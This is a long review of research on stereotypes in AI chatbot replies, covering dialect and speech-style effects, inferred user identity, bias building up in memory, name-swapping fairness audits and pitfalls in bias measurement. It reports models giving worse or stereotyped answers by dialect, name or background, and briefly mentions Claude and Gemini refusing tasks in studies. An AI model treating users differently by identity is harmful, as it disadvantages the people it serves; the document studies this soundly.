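For Claude Haiku, the role instruction removed two thirds of the gap. The model stopped calling writers of African American English "lazy", "dirty" or "stupid", and when it had to choose between two jobs, it chose software engineer for 6 of the 15 writers instead of 1. Step-by-step reasoning worked about as well, partly because Claude began refusing to choose adjectives or guess names.

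Llama's results are harder to interpret. Under the role instruction, its score for African American English hardly changed (3.52 to 3.55), and the gap grew because the score for Standard American English fell. With so few sentences, that increase could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the instruction helped. Step-by-step reasoning more clearly widened the gap in trust. Llama answered that it would trust 11 of the 15 writers of Standard American English and 7 of the 15 writers of African American English with an important task, but these numbers changed to 14 and 2 when it reasoned step by step. The model may have used the extra reasoning to justify an initial judgment, although the experiment can't show that.

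Asking a chatbot to avoid bias is easy and sometimes works. But a professor who requests a letter about Kelly can't tell whether the instruction worked without also requesting the same letter about Joseph, preferably several times. The instruction can also fail in serious settings. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, gaps appeared despite an instruction not to discriminate.

Developers are better placed to use these findings. They can test an instruction on thousands of prompts, keep it only if it works for their model, and run a critique before the user sees the answer. Critique and revision produced the smallest gap for all three models. However, this method requires several model calls per answer, and the evidence comes from only 15 sentence pairs.

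### Dialect and habits of speech

Users can leave loaded assumptions out of a prompt or add a request for fairness, but they always write in some dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave models texts with matching content in African American English and Standardized American English, none of which mentioned race, and asked about the writers. According to *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, the models made more negative inferences about writers of African American English, assigned them less prestigious jobs and judged them more harshly in criminal cases.

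The 2026 replication found the pattern in at least one newer commercial model. When asked to choose between software engineer and janitor with no extra instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked janitor for 14 of 15 sentences in African American English and 8 of 15 in Standard American English. Llama and Phi-4 Mini showed little or no difference on that question. The sentences were about everyday matters such as being tired after work, so their content gave no reason to pick either job.

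Gendered habits of speech are subtler cues to identity. For *It's How You Ask*, the Johns Hopkins research on language associated with women, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One version added features that linguists have found more often in women's English: hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), words such as "we" and "our", and expressive adjectives such as "lovely". The other removed them. In one pair, one version asked the chatbot to "compose an email" about a mid-year review, and the other began "Let's compose an email together".

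GPT-4, Gemma, Mistral and Llama generally answered the first kind of request in plainer language. In GPT-4's replies, the difference in formality was statistically significant for all three types of document. There is little evidence that replies were also shorter, since only GPT-4's emails had significantly fewer words. Replies to the two versions were equally polite and confident in tone.

A plainer, more readable email may serve its sender better than a formal one, and the main experiment didn't measure how recipients would react. The prompts also used features such as hedges and tag questions more often than most people do. In a large collection of real prompts, hedges appeared in about 5 percent of full sentences and tag questions in fewer than 1 percent, so the effect in everyday use is probably smaller.

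Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use this style as a proxy for gender. Their own test with names casts doubt on that. When they told the model to sign off with a typical man's or woman's name, the name had virtually no effect on the reply, although the effect of the style remained. A model that was reacting to the user's presumed gender should have reacted to the name as well, unless it took the sign-off to be somebody else's. (The effect of users' own names in ChatGPT is a separate matter.)

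They also tested whether the models were copying the prompt's style, and found that the prompt's formality explained at most 3.7 percent of the variation in the replies' formality. This doesn't rule out copying, because a factor can explain little of the variation between individual replies and still account for an average difference between two groups. The effect may therefore involve no stereotype about women, although women would still get plainer replies more often if they use these features more.

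A study of programming provides some counter-evidence. In *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026) compared coding prompts from 15 men and 13 women. The women used more hedges and personal pronouns, but both groups mostly phrased their requests indirectly. In a separate experiment with set tasks, men and women got equally correct code. Artificial prompts with stereotypically male or female wording also produced similarly correct code, with pass rates between 54 and 57 percent, but the code from the female-worded prompts was longer and easier to maintain.

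When AI reviewers assessed the code from the set tasks, they approved 70.6 percent of women's submissions and 62.9 percent of men's. The difference is less certain than the number of reviews suggests, because there were only 97 submissions, each reviewed about eleven times. A habit of speech that results in a less formal email may do no harm when the task has a correct answer.

### Guesses about who is asking

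Models also pick up hints about a user's identity from the topics the user raises. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated 14,000 conversations in which a user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. In some, every topic was stereotypically associated with one group, such as miso soup with Asian people or beer with men. The researchers examined what three open models had inferred by using probes, simple programs that learn to read an attribute from a model's internal activity.

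After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified Gemma's user as Asian in 98.8 percent of conversations, compared with 7.4 percent after neutral topics. The inferred identity could also affect the output. When a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Users could not uncover the guess by asking about it, because replies to direct questions such as "What is my race?" named the stereotyped group no more than 2 percent of the time. Even when users stated their gender, the probe found the wrong one in Llama up to 38.6 percent of the time if they then discussed topics associated with another gender. In Gemma, the wrong gender also appeared more often in answers to indirect questions, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

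Neplenbroek and colleagues could shift the models' internal activity back toward the identity a user had stated. The same method worked poorly when the user had stated no identity and the model was meant to assume none. Real conversations rarely contain six stereotypes in a row. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses, so the changed stories and answers are stronger evidence than the probe results, though the changes occurred for fewer groups.

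Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, placed each of 8,011 real conversations, from 1,396 people, before questions about medical symptoms, legal rights, benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. The right answer did not depend on who was asking. In some of these areas, Llama 3 and Qwen3 gave Black and white users, or women and men, significantly different answers to more than half of the questions. The models recommended lower salaries for non-white users than for white ones, but higher salaries for women than for men.

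That share overstates how often an ordinary answer would change. Kearney and colleagues chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was most uncertain, and with thousands of chats even a slight shift in probability is statistically significant. People in different groups also discussed different topics, so the models may have responded to the topic of the earlier chat as well as to the way the person wrote.

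Users sometimes state their background outright. MIT News reports research in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were sometimes less accurate for people with weaker English or less formal education, refused them more often and occasionally answered in a patronising tone. The study gave the models this information in short biographies, according to Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking*. People who mention that they left school early, perhaps hoping for a simpler explanation, may get a worse answer as a result.

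### Bias that builds up in memory

Stored memory lets a cue from one conversation affect another. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that earlier interaction often makes models more sycophantic. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether earlier interaction can also make them more biased.

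They gave six models a memory system and simulated 100 exchanges on ordinary exam-style questions. In up to 30 percent of the exchanges, a program wrapped the question in a story containing a prejudice, for example by having the user blame a setback on some group. The question itself remained legitimate. After every 20 exchanges, the researchers had the model score people on matters such as salary or trustworthiness. The people's qualifications were identical and only their group differed. The measure of bias was the spread between the groups' average scores:

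spread = √(average of (group's average score − overall average)²)

In an invented example, a model gives three groups average scores of 60, 62 and 70 out of 100. These differ from the overall average of 64 by −4, −2 and 6, so the spread (standard deviation) is about 4.3. The spread would be zero if every group had the same average score.

The spread barely changed for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, even when 30 percent of the exchanges contained a prejudice. DeepSeek-V3.1's spread grew by 5.65 points over 80 exchanges with one memory system and by 1.72 with another. The design of the memory system, which users rarely choose, therefore made a large difference.

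Prejudice about one group could also affect others. When the researchers introduced a single type of bias, the spread increased in about 70 percent of the comparisons involving a different type, compared with the roughly half expected by chance. Prejudice about age, however, often reduced other biases.

A standing fairness instruction did little. With one memory system, it reduced the growth in spread by 4.3 percent for DeepSeek and 15.2 percent for Claude 3 Haiku. Ma and colleagues found that it sometimes led models to overcompensate by scoring marginalised groups too high, which also increases the spread. It worked better to have a second model check each retrieved memory and label any bias before the main model used it. This cut the growth by 43 to 55 percent when DeepSeek was the checker, but the small Llama 3.2 was mostly ineffective in that role.

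The simulated user expressed the prejudice and so bears some blame. But the later request for a salary estimate contains no trace of it, so rewording that request would not address the prejudice expressed earlier. The person who loses out may be a job candidate from a group the user never mentioned.

### What "prompt better" asks of different people

Advice to leave out a loaded assumption is about equally easy for everyone to follow, but advice to avoid cues in dialect or habits of speech is harder for some users than for others. People don't adopt African American English as a prompting technique, and most people who write "maybe we could" aren't trying to signal anything. Users whose ordinary English already resembles the favoured style don't have to change anything, while others have to notice the habit, guess that it affects the reply and reword each request before sending it.

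Even an expert can feel that pressure; in Dobson's *When 'I think' costs you* (2026), Van Koevering recalls thinking "I should be more careful in my emails" on seeing the results. Van Koevering and Field nevertheless argue that telling users to write more directly unfairly burdens them. Users could have a program rephrase their prompts, but somebody has to pay for the extra text, which in effect puts a price on language associated with women. Janzen and colleagues similarly warn against teaching a single "expert" style, which could marginalise students who don't sound like the stereotype of a confident programmer.

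Developers could rephrase prompts automatically, which would spare users the work but could also override a style they wanted. Van Koevering and Field would rather have developers train models to write for the document's audience than to take their tone from the request. Their politeness result suggests that this is feasible, since the prompts with features associated with women contained 7 to 60 times as much polite language as the others, but the models' replies to them were no more or less polite.

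## Evidence from real conversations and from users

Researchers wrote most of the prompts in the experiments and audits so far, often to make stereotypes easy to detect. Their results don't establish how often stereotypes appear in ordinary use, or whether users notice them and can prevent them.

### Replaying real chats under other names

The largest study of ordinary use, OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025), tested whether ChatGPT answers people differently depending on their names. First-person fairness means fairness toward the user, as opposed to third parties such as job applicants. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 percent of chats, most often through its memory feature.

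One example is a request from a public collection of chats: "suggest 5 simple projects for ece". The abbreviation can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95 percent of the time when the stored name was Anthony, and about half the time when it was Ashley. The missing-information account predicts this difference, and writing out the abbreviation would probably have removed it.

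For the main study, the researchers took the first message of each chat and generated replies to it with a man's or a woman's name stored, using 15 common names for each gender. They tested six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They also removed the few prompts that revealed the user's gender or race.

GPT-4o then judged pairs of replies, one for a woman's name and one for a man's, without knowing which was which. It had to decide whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, and in which direction. The researchers hid the genders because GPT-4o had otherwise called nearly any difference harmful, often even after they swapped the labels. The score subtracts stereotypes that run the opposite way:

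harm score = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that fit it in reverse

The subtraction removes differences that arise by chance. If both names got education projects half the time, a quarter of the pairs would give education to the woman and engineering to the man, and another quarter would do the opposite, so the score would be zero. The actual figures for "ece" give shares of about 0.475 and 0.025, so the score is about 0.45 if every such pair counts as a harmful stereotype.

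To check GPT-4o's judgements, the researchers had 40 people rate each of roughly 50 pairs for every comparison between groups.

| Comparison | Correlation between GPT-4o and human raters | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

GPT-4o's ratings matched human ratings well on gender but poorly on the comparison between Hispanic and white names. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two large Llama models matched the human gender ratings about as well, which eases the concern about using an OpenAI model to judge OpenAI's chatbots. But the sample was stratified, presumably to include many clear cases, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than in everyday chats.

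### How often the name mattered

Eloundou and colleagues tried to sort about a million real prompts into 66 common tasks in nine domains, such as education, employment and travel, but about two thirds fitted none of the tasks. For GPT-4o mini, the average harm score for gender was a fraction of 1 percent in every domain. A separate comparison of 100,000 random chats showed no statistically significant differences between men's and women's names in qualities such as accuracy and clarity.

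GPT-3.5 Turbo scored worst among the models, and open-ended writing tasks, especially "write a story", scored highest among the tasks. This is probably because a story lets the model choose the hero, plot and tone, so a name can influence more of the reply than in a maths problem with one right answer. GPT-4o mini, for example, gave stories a female main character more often when the user had a woman's name. The difference between tasks fits the weak form of the claim, but stories differ from maths problems in more than how much the prompt specifies.

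Some of the differences were too small for any user to notice. When people asked for a recommendation letter, which may be a draft about themselves, GPT-4o judged the reply under a woman's name to be more personal in 52.7 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected if there were no difference. GPT-4o's ratings of style were also less reliable than its ratings of gender stereotypes, so this is only weak evidence of a gap like the one in the letters for Kelly and Joseph.

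The same study provides some of the best evidence on how much a developer can change without help from users. The researchers replayed prompts on versions of the models from before and after reinforcement learning. Before this training, GPT-4o mini's answer to the prompt "What is 44:4" was about a ratio of adults to infants for Melissa, and about chromosomes and genetic algorithms for Anthony. Afterwards, both received the answer that 44 divided by 4 equals 11.

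Across 19 tasks and four models, harm scores after training were about a fifth of their earlier level, although other late-stage measures may have contributed. The reduction was largest in GPT-4o mini, where about 8 percent of the earlier bias remained, and smallest in GPT-4 Turbo, where about 37 percent remained. Both versions of each model received the same prompts, so the users' wording can't explain the improvement. OpenAI's later training evidently made replies depend less on the user's name, even though preference training may narrow a chatbot's output.

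*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), the longer version of the paper, points out that differences no single user detects could reinforce stereotypes in aggregate, even at a low rate. Suppose a chatbot knows the user's name in 100 million chats a day and has a harm score of 0.1 percent. On balance, in about 100,000 of those chats, the user would have received a less stereotyped reply under a name of the other gender.

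### Results for later models

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report published with the model, includes a harder version of the test. The simulated user begins with "Hi, I'm Ashley" or another name and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". The test uses more than 600 prompts that had all produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. OpenAI divides the result by ten because it chose the prompts to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic.

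| Model | Implied score on the hard prompts | Score OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 12.8% | 1.28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 1.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 0.88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.2% | 1.12% |

These scores show no clear trend. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as on par with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of the other two. The reported scores look worse than those in the 2025 paper, but the prompts differ and dividing by ten is only a rough conversion. The figure of about 1 percent for everyday chats is an estimate. OpenAI expects its models to be less biased in typical use than on the test.

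Prompts that GPT-4o mini once handled badly may also fail to reveal newer models' errors. OpenAI uses the same prompts in its system card for GPT-5.6, still with GPT-4o as the judge.

### How minimal everyday prompts are

"Minimal" describes some common uses of chatbots well and others badly. Some real prompts, such as "What is 44:4", are as short as any in the laboratory, and asking for a birthday message, a joke or a restaurant recommendation takes only a line. But at least ten of the 66 tasks that Eloundou and colleagues identified, including checking grammar, summarising a text, debugging code and reviewing a legal document, usually require the user to paste in material.

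Average prompt length would be a poor measure of how much users say about their situation. Someone who pastes in a ten-page contract and types "review this" has sent a very long prompt without saying which side they are on.

Users can also add detail after the first message. An engineering student who receives ideas for finger painting will see the mistake at once and correct it. Starting with a short request and refining it can be sensible, as long as the wrong guess is visible. A user is much less likely to correct a slightly warmer tone in a letter.

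The name-swapping study doesn't directly compare detailed prompts with vague ones. Researchers could do this by sorting real prompts by how much they specify and calculating the harm score at each level. They wouldn't need OpenAI's private data, since Eloundou and colleagues also used two public collections of chats, LMSYS and WildChat.

### What real chats reveal and what they hide

Eloundou and colleagues mixed 18,900 random prompts from real chats with the same number from an established test of decisions about people, such as loan approvals. A program that grouped the prompts by similarity, without knowing their origin, separated the two sets almost perfectly (99.7 percent). A gap in a hiring experiment is therefore weak evidence about a typical ChatGPT conversation, though it matters a great deal to applicants if an employer builds a screening tool with the model.

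Name-swapping, however, detects only differences between users. If a chatbot gives both Anthony and Ashley a story with a male pilot and a female flight attendant, the harm score is zero. ChatGPT's low scores are therefore compatible with the heavily stereotyped casting that audits have found in open-ended stories, and they don't mean that fewer than 1 percent of replies contain a stereotype.

The method also keeps the user's message fixed, so it can't measure the effects of dialect, habits of speech or choice of topic, a limitation that Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge. They extended the method from names to stated facts by storing a sentence such as "I'm a woman" and comparing the replies with those for a profile that gave only the country. Of seven such profiles, which also covered religion, disability and non-binary gender, the one for a woman produced the most harmful stereotypes,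 though it scored lower than a woman's name did.

With laboratory prompts, researchers can fill these gaps by changing one detail at a time and examining what everyone receives by default. Outsiders can also repeat these tests, which they can't do with studies of OpenAI's private chats. But researchers can't tell from a laboratory result how many people will type a similar prompt.

### A contest to find biased answers

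A contest at Penn State tested whether people could find biased answers without specialist techniques. *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2025) analyses the entries from this "Bias-a-thon", which ran for three weeks in late 2023. Students, staff and faculty could use any publicly available AI tool, and about three quarters of the entries used ChatGPT. The 52 participants submitted 75 valid prompts, with screenshots of the replies.

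The entries that Guo and colleagues could reproduce covered eight types of bias: gender; race, ethnicity and religion; age; disability; language; history; culture; and politics. Some entries came from simple open-ended requests. One participant asked for ten love stories and received none about a gay couple. According to Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*, the winning entry showed that models favored conventional beauty, judging people with clear skin more trustworthy than people with acne.

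Another participant's images show how added detail can strengthen a default. When the participant asked for academics at a conference, the images included both men and women. Specifying a computer science conference produced more men, and when the participant asked about academics winning awards, everyone in the picture was male. This is one person's account of a few images, but the pattern resembles the effect of adding "competent" to a portrait prompt.

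Guo and colleagues retested 66 of the prompts on nine models and, using a lenient rule, counted 53 (80 percent) as reproducible. They had rewritten 35 prompts as choices between two options, and counted each of these if any model chose the same option more than 70 percent of the time. Either option qualified, so a consistent choice against the stereotype would also have counted. The other 31 prompts asked for free text and counted if any model produced even one biased reply.

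The averages are more informative than the 80 percent figure. On the free-text prompts, 17 to 29 percent of replies, depending on the model, showed the bias the participant had reported. Even prompts people had designed to draw out bias usually failed to do so on a given attempt, at least with these models.

Penn State's account goes further and describes intuitive prompts as "just as effective" as technical methods. The paper doesn't support that comparison, because it sorts participants' and experts' strategies into a diagram but doesn't compare their success rates. Both groups used some of the same strategies, such as giving the model a role or a hypothetical scenario. Participants also relied on their knowledge of history, religion or under-represented groups, while experts have used automated methods that exploit technical weaknesses.

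"Lay" also needs some qualification, because the nine participants the researchers interviewed included people from computer science, cybersecurity and informatics. A public contest run by the US Defense Department is further evidence that finding bias doesn't require programming. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) reports that the winner, a security professional, found that the model tended to assume superior officers were male and frequently answered "yes, sir!"

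These participants were looking for bias and competing for prizes, so their success doesn't indicate how often other users encounter it. It does show that people can recognise some stereotypes when they know to look, but not whether they would notice one while trying to finish a letter or a presentation.

### Coaching people while they write

Software could remind users to look for bias as they write prompts. Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 344 people recruited online asked an image generator for a character of their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to coaching on inclusive prompts (warnings and suggested rewordings), coaching on detailed prompts or no coaching.

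People who received the inclusive coaching reported being more aware of bias in AI than those who received none. They were also more confident that they could write effective prompts than either other group, and felt better able to judge how far to trust the system. But both kinds of coaching made the experience more frustrating. Some participants resented what felt like "a slap on the wrist", and the tool even warned one person who had asked for "a cute toad".

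These results are participants' own ratings, so they don't show that the coached group's images were less stereotyped. Some participants complained that the tool warned them about bias and then produced a biased image. Greater confidence could be a problem if it leads people to check the images less carefully.

One suggested rewording also shows that making a prompt more inclusive can make it less specific. When a user asked for beautiful girls in a forest, the tool proposed "enchanting individuals in a forest". The new prompt no longer focuses on girls' looks, but it leaves the individuals' gender to the image generator. In the portrait experiment by Weinmann and colleagues, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion mostly drew women when asked for "a person", so a user who accepted the suggestion could still get a picture of beautiful girls.

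Comparing the images from all three groups would be more useful than another survey. If detailed coaching reduced stereotypes as much as inclusive coaching did, that would support the missing-information account.

### Whether users notice bias, or mind it

In-Mind concludes that users find it extremely difficult to spot bias in generated content even after being alerted to it, citing *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. As the title indicates, people's own views shifted after they wrote with a biased assistant. The study concerned opinions on social issues, so it is indirect evidence about stereotypes in stories or letters. But if users' views move toward the suggestions they receive, those suggestions will look less biased to them, which makes users poor judges of bias in their own chatbot.

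Users don't always prefer the less stereotyped answer. In-Mind describes a 2023 study, *When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI*, in which Wang and colleagues built a system that recommended college majors without using the user's gender. Participants preferred the biased version, and they rated suggestions that went against gender stereotypes significantly lower than those that fitted them.

In-Mind attributes this to people's own ideas about which roles suit their gender. Alternatively, the biased system may have predicted their interests more accurately because those interests already differed by gender. A student may sincerely prefer nursing to engineering and still have had fewer chances to discover engineering. In either case, asking users which suggestion they like best will tend to favour the stereotype.

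This complicates the idea that users could prevent stereotyped answers by writing better prompts. A student who adds details about their interests may get a better recommendation, but may also reject a good one because it is unfamiliar.

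## What the measurements can and cannot show

When a longer prompt lowers a bias score, the model may be relying less on a stereotype, or the score may have fallen because of how researchers wrote the prompt or counted the replies. These problems affect evidence both for and against the claim about short prompts.

### Prompts that contain the answer

If a prompt states that the engineer is a woman, the story can't show a male default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people send a short request for a story about an engineer, and the chatbot makes the engineer a man 800 times. Another 1,000 people send longer requests. Of these, 250 ask for a man, 250 ask for a woman, and 500 add only details that have nothing to do with gender. The chatbot does as it is told and otherwise behaves as before:

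men = 250 + 0 + (0.8 × 500) = 650

The overall share of men has fallen from 80 to 65 percent, but the model still chooses a man 80 percent of the time when the request leaves the engineer's gender open. To measure this default, researchers can analyse the 500 open requests separately, or score something that every prompt leaves open, such as the gender of the engineer's boss.

In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a version of the BBQ question test for Bangladesh, the models' bias scores were close to the maximum of +1 when the text identified the stereotyped person as the answer, and most were close to −1 when it identified the other person. The scores were this extreme because the models answered from the text. The useful figure is the difference in accuracy between the two versions, which was at most 0.3 percentage points for the two commercial models.

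### Changes that come together

If a professor adds to the prompt that Kelly captained the women's football team and the letter changes, the cause could be the achievement, the reference to gender or the prompt's extra length.

Even apparently irrelevant words can affect a score. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (Selvam, Dev and colleagues, 2022) used a test in which an engineer tells a client "that he would need to make all future payments on time". The model has to decide who "he" is, and the test counts how often its answer changes when "he" becomes "she". On the original sentences, the model SpanBERT appeared less biased than a small version of UnifiedQA. When the researchers added details, such as the client having just returned from the beach, SpanBERT appeared more biased.

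The remark lengthens the sentence and also moves the client further from the pronoun. Selvam and colleagues also added adjectives, describing engineers as "cruel" and clients as "wise", which a model may associate with one gender. The remedy is to add one kind of material at a time and use filler to keep the prompts the same length.

### Choosing a standard

Suppose that 90 percent of people in an occupation are men, that 95 percent of those in the training text are men, and that a chatbot makes 70 percent of its characters in that occupation men. Its stories favour men compared with an equal split, but favour women compared with the actual workforce. The model has also weakened the stereotype found in its training text.

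In the stories about 106 occupations that Chen and colleagues studied, GPT-4o's share of men was on average 19 percentage points below the US labour figures, so by that standard it was biased toward women. The conclusion that its stories were still stereotyped depends on how the occupations ranked by share of men, and for GPT-4o that evidence is weak. The paper's measure of agreement implies that GPT-4o put about 77 percent of pairs of occupations in the same order as the labour statistics, and 78 percent in the same order as people's stereotypes. For Gemma 2 27B, the figures were 81 and 86 percent. The stereotype ratings come from a 2003 study, so they may not match what people believe now.

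The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of standard. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, used two formulas that both treat equal shares as ideal:

skew = average of (share of men − share of women)

distance from parity = average of |share of men − share of women|

If a model makes every engineer a man and every nurse a woman, the two occupations cancel out and the skew is 0, but the distance from parity is 1, the highest possible value.

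In-Mind points out that no census records traits, which makes them harder to judge than occupations, and warns that American figures are a poor default for the rest of the world. Researchers studying stories about occupations can publish the raw shares and compare them with several standards. To study traits, they can compare how two people with identical records are described. This doesn't require knowing what proportion of women are warm, because Kelly's and Joseph's letters should describe the same record in the same way.

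### Small changes in wording

Rewording a test without changing its meaning can reverse the result. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) tested whether the language model RoBERTa associated positive traits more with men or with women. When the test sentences used "is" before the trait, the model associated 22 percent of the traits more with men. The figure was 67 percent with "was" and 6 percent with "can be described as".

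*Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2024) tested 12 models on BBQ's gender questions in nine formats. The formats differed only in the task instruction and in whether the answer options were labelled with capital or lowercase letters. On questions whose text contained the answer, Llama 2 13B's bias score varied by 34 points across formats, on a scale from −100 to 100. Adding four worked examples to the prompt cut this range to under 8 points. Several other models chose the right answer only about a third of the time, no better than guessing among three options, so some of the variation may reflect confusion about the task.

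Newer models are less erratic, but wording still matters. *BiAxisBias* (2026) compared the effect of rewording with random variation. When researchers asked the same question in three equivalent ways, 10.5 percent of the models' choices changed at least once. When they repeated identical wording three times, in a smaller sample, 6.3 percent changed. More than half of the apparent effect of rewording may therefore have been chance. Across five wordings, each model's overall score still varied by 5 to 14 percentage points.

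The direction of a bias is usually more stable than its size. GPT-4.1-mini's score on the English questions in *BanglaBBQ* ranged from 0.26 to 0.48 depending on the wording, but always favoured the stereotype. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) gave six models moral dilemmas and then revealed who one of the people in them was. The size of the effect varied with the wording, but in every version the models' answers shifted against that person much more often than in their favour.

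Rewording can also show whether a good score is misleading. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), GPT-6 Luna rated the people of different places on qualities such as intelligence. Its bias score was close to zero because it rated nearly everyone about 5 on a scale from 0 to 9.9. Yet its intelligence ratings tended to be lower for places with higher infant mortality, and this pattern held under every rewording except one that reversed the scale. A small spread can hide a consistent ranking, so researchers should report both.

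The best remedy is to use many paraphrases and report the whole range of results. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) combined three versions each of a prompt's heading, instructions and ending with two arrangements of the parts, giving 54 prompts per question. It left the test sentences unchanged, partly because a language model paraphrasing them could add its own biases.

A comparison between one short prompt and one long prompt is weak evidence, because rewording a prompt can itself change the results. A single word may matter, such as "typical" in Spennemann's requests for librarians. Basu and Chakraborty wrote their main set of contexts from one template, and most of the gossip effects they found were between 3 and 7 points. Those effects are no larger than the changes that rewording alone produced in *BiAxisBias*, although they are averages over many comparisons and come from a different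 test.

### Whether a test predicts real use

A test can give stable results and still measure the wrong thing. Seshadri and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Blodgett and colleagues examined four bias benchmarks and found unstated assumptions and a lack of clarity about what the items measured. Tests of skin-tone associations illustrate the problem. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, note that words such as "dark" and "light" also have good and bad connotations unrelated to skin. A model that pairs "light" with pleasant words may be reacting to those connotations.

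A low score can also mean that a model didn't understand the question. When Basu and Chakraborty tested four models with new items in Swahili and Yoruba, the models almost never chose the stereotype. On items translated from English into the same languages, they chose it 52 to 79 percent of the time. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the low scores to the models' limited language ability.

Lum and colleagues call many benchmarks "trick tests" because they use contrived situations to elicit bias. They compared three such tests with three more realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, inventing customer profiles and producing exercises for English learners. The middle-sized of three Llama 2 models was the least biased on all three trick tests. But on the realistic tasks, each scored on three measures of bias, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected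 on average from picking a model at random.

Nine comparisons among three closely related models are too few to prove that trick tests are useless, although results for four PaLM models were similar. The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results, so a company that finds little bias in bedtime stories can't assume that its customer profiles are fair.

Nicolas and Caliskan (2025), in *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about simple tests. They asked four models, including ChatGPT 4.5, for the characteristics associated with 87 social categories, such as genders, races and occupations. The answers predicted how the models portrayed the same categories in stories. A direct question about nurses can therefore be informative even though few users would ask it.

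The two findings are compatible. Lum and colleagues asked whether a test identifies the least biased model, while Nicolas and Caliskan asked whether it predicts what a model will write about a particular group. A test could make those predictions well and still fail to identify the least biased model. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing* (2025) suggests another reason, which is that a test predicts behaviour better when the two are equally specific. It cites research on people in which attitudes toward Afrocentric hair predicted reactions to a case of hair discrimination better than general attitudes toward Black people did. Similarly, a question about who "he" refers to may be too different from writing a bedtime story to predict who the story's hero will be.

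Open-ended answers can also reveal differences that rating scales miss. *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of Nicolas and Caliskan's study, describes research in which Americans rated nurses and doctors as about equally warm and competent. When asked to describe them freely, people mostly mentioned nurses' warmth and doctors' competence. A chatbot could likewise rate Kelly and Joseph equally but still focus her letter on kindness and his on research, so researchers should test claims about letters by examining letters.

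### Refusals, judges and guesses about identity

Chatbots sometimes refuse to answer, and leaving out those cases can distort a comparison. In pilot tests for *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (Ostrow and Lopez, 2025), Gemini refused about a third of the prompts. The researchers turned off its safety settings for the main study after finding that these made little difference to the answers it did give. In one task, human participants could describe a group with negative words such as "cold". The models generally refused to use such words, so the researchers gave them only positive ones. This partly explains why the models' descriptions look kinder than the participants'.

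If detailed prompts trigger more refusals than short ones, the remaining replies are no longer comparable. Researchers should count refusals as a separate outcome for each group and each type of prompt.

When stereotypes are rare, an automated judge's false positives can also hide much of a prompt's effect. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 replies contain a stereotype, and that a judge catches 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It flags 18 replies correctly and 49 wrongly, for a total of 67, more than three times the true number. If a better prompt halves the true number to 10, the judge flags about 59, so the measured drop is about an eighth instead of half.

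These numbers are invented, but real judges also make mistakes. *StereoTales* reports systematic blind spots in how language models judge the harm of stereotypes, and in OpenAI's name-swapping study, GPT-4o agreed poorly with people about Hispanic and white names. A check against human ratings has to cover every group in the study, because a model that agrees with people about gender may not agree with them about ethnicity.

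Researchers often have to infer a character's gender. Chen and colleagues used first names, and their program agreed with hand labels in 98.8 percent of 3,000 stories. They avoided pronouns because a story may have several characters or a first-person narrator. Lum and colleagues counted gendered pronouns and dropped any text without them, so a model that avoids them in half its stories is judged only on the other half. Neither method has a category for non-binary characters. Race is harder to infer than gender, since a name gives only a probability. Adding a category for unclear cases would reduce these errors, as would hand-checking a sample from each group.

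### Fair answers from an unequal process

A model can also give the requested answer while processing two groups differently. Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to study something similar in people. Participants sort words or faces into categories as fast as they can, and they usually respond faster when the categories are paired in ways that match common associations, such as men with careers and women with family.

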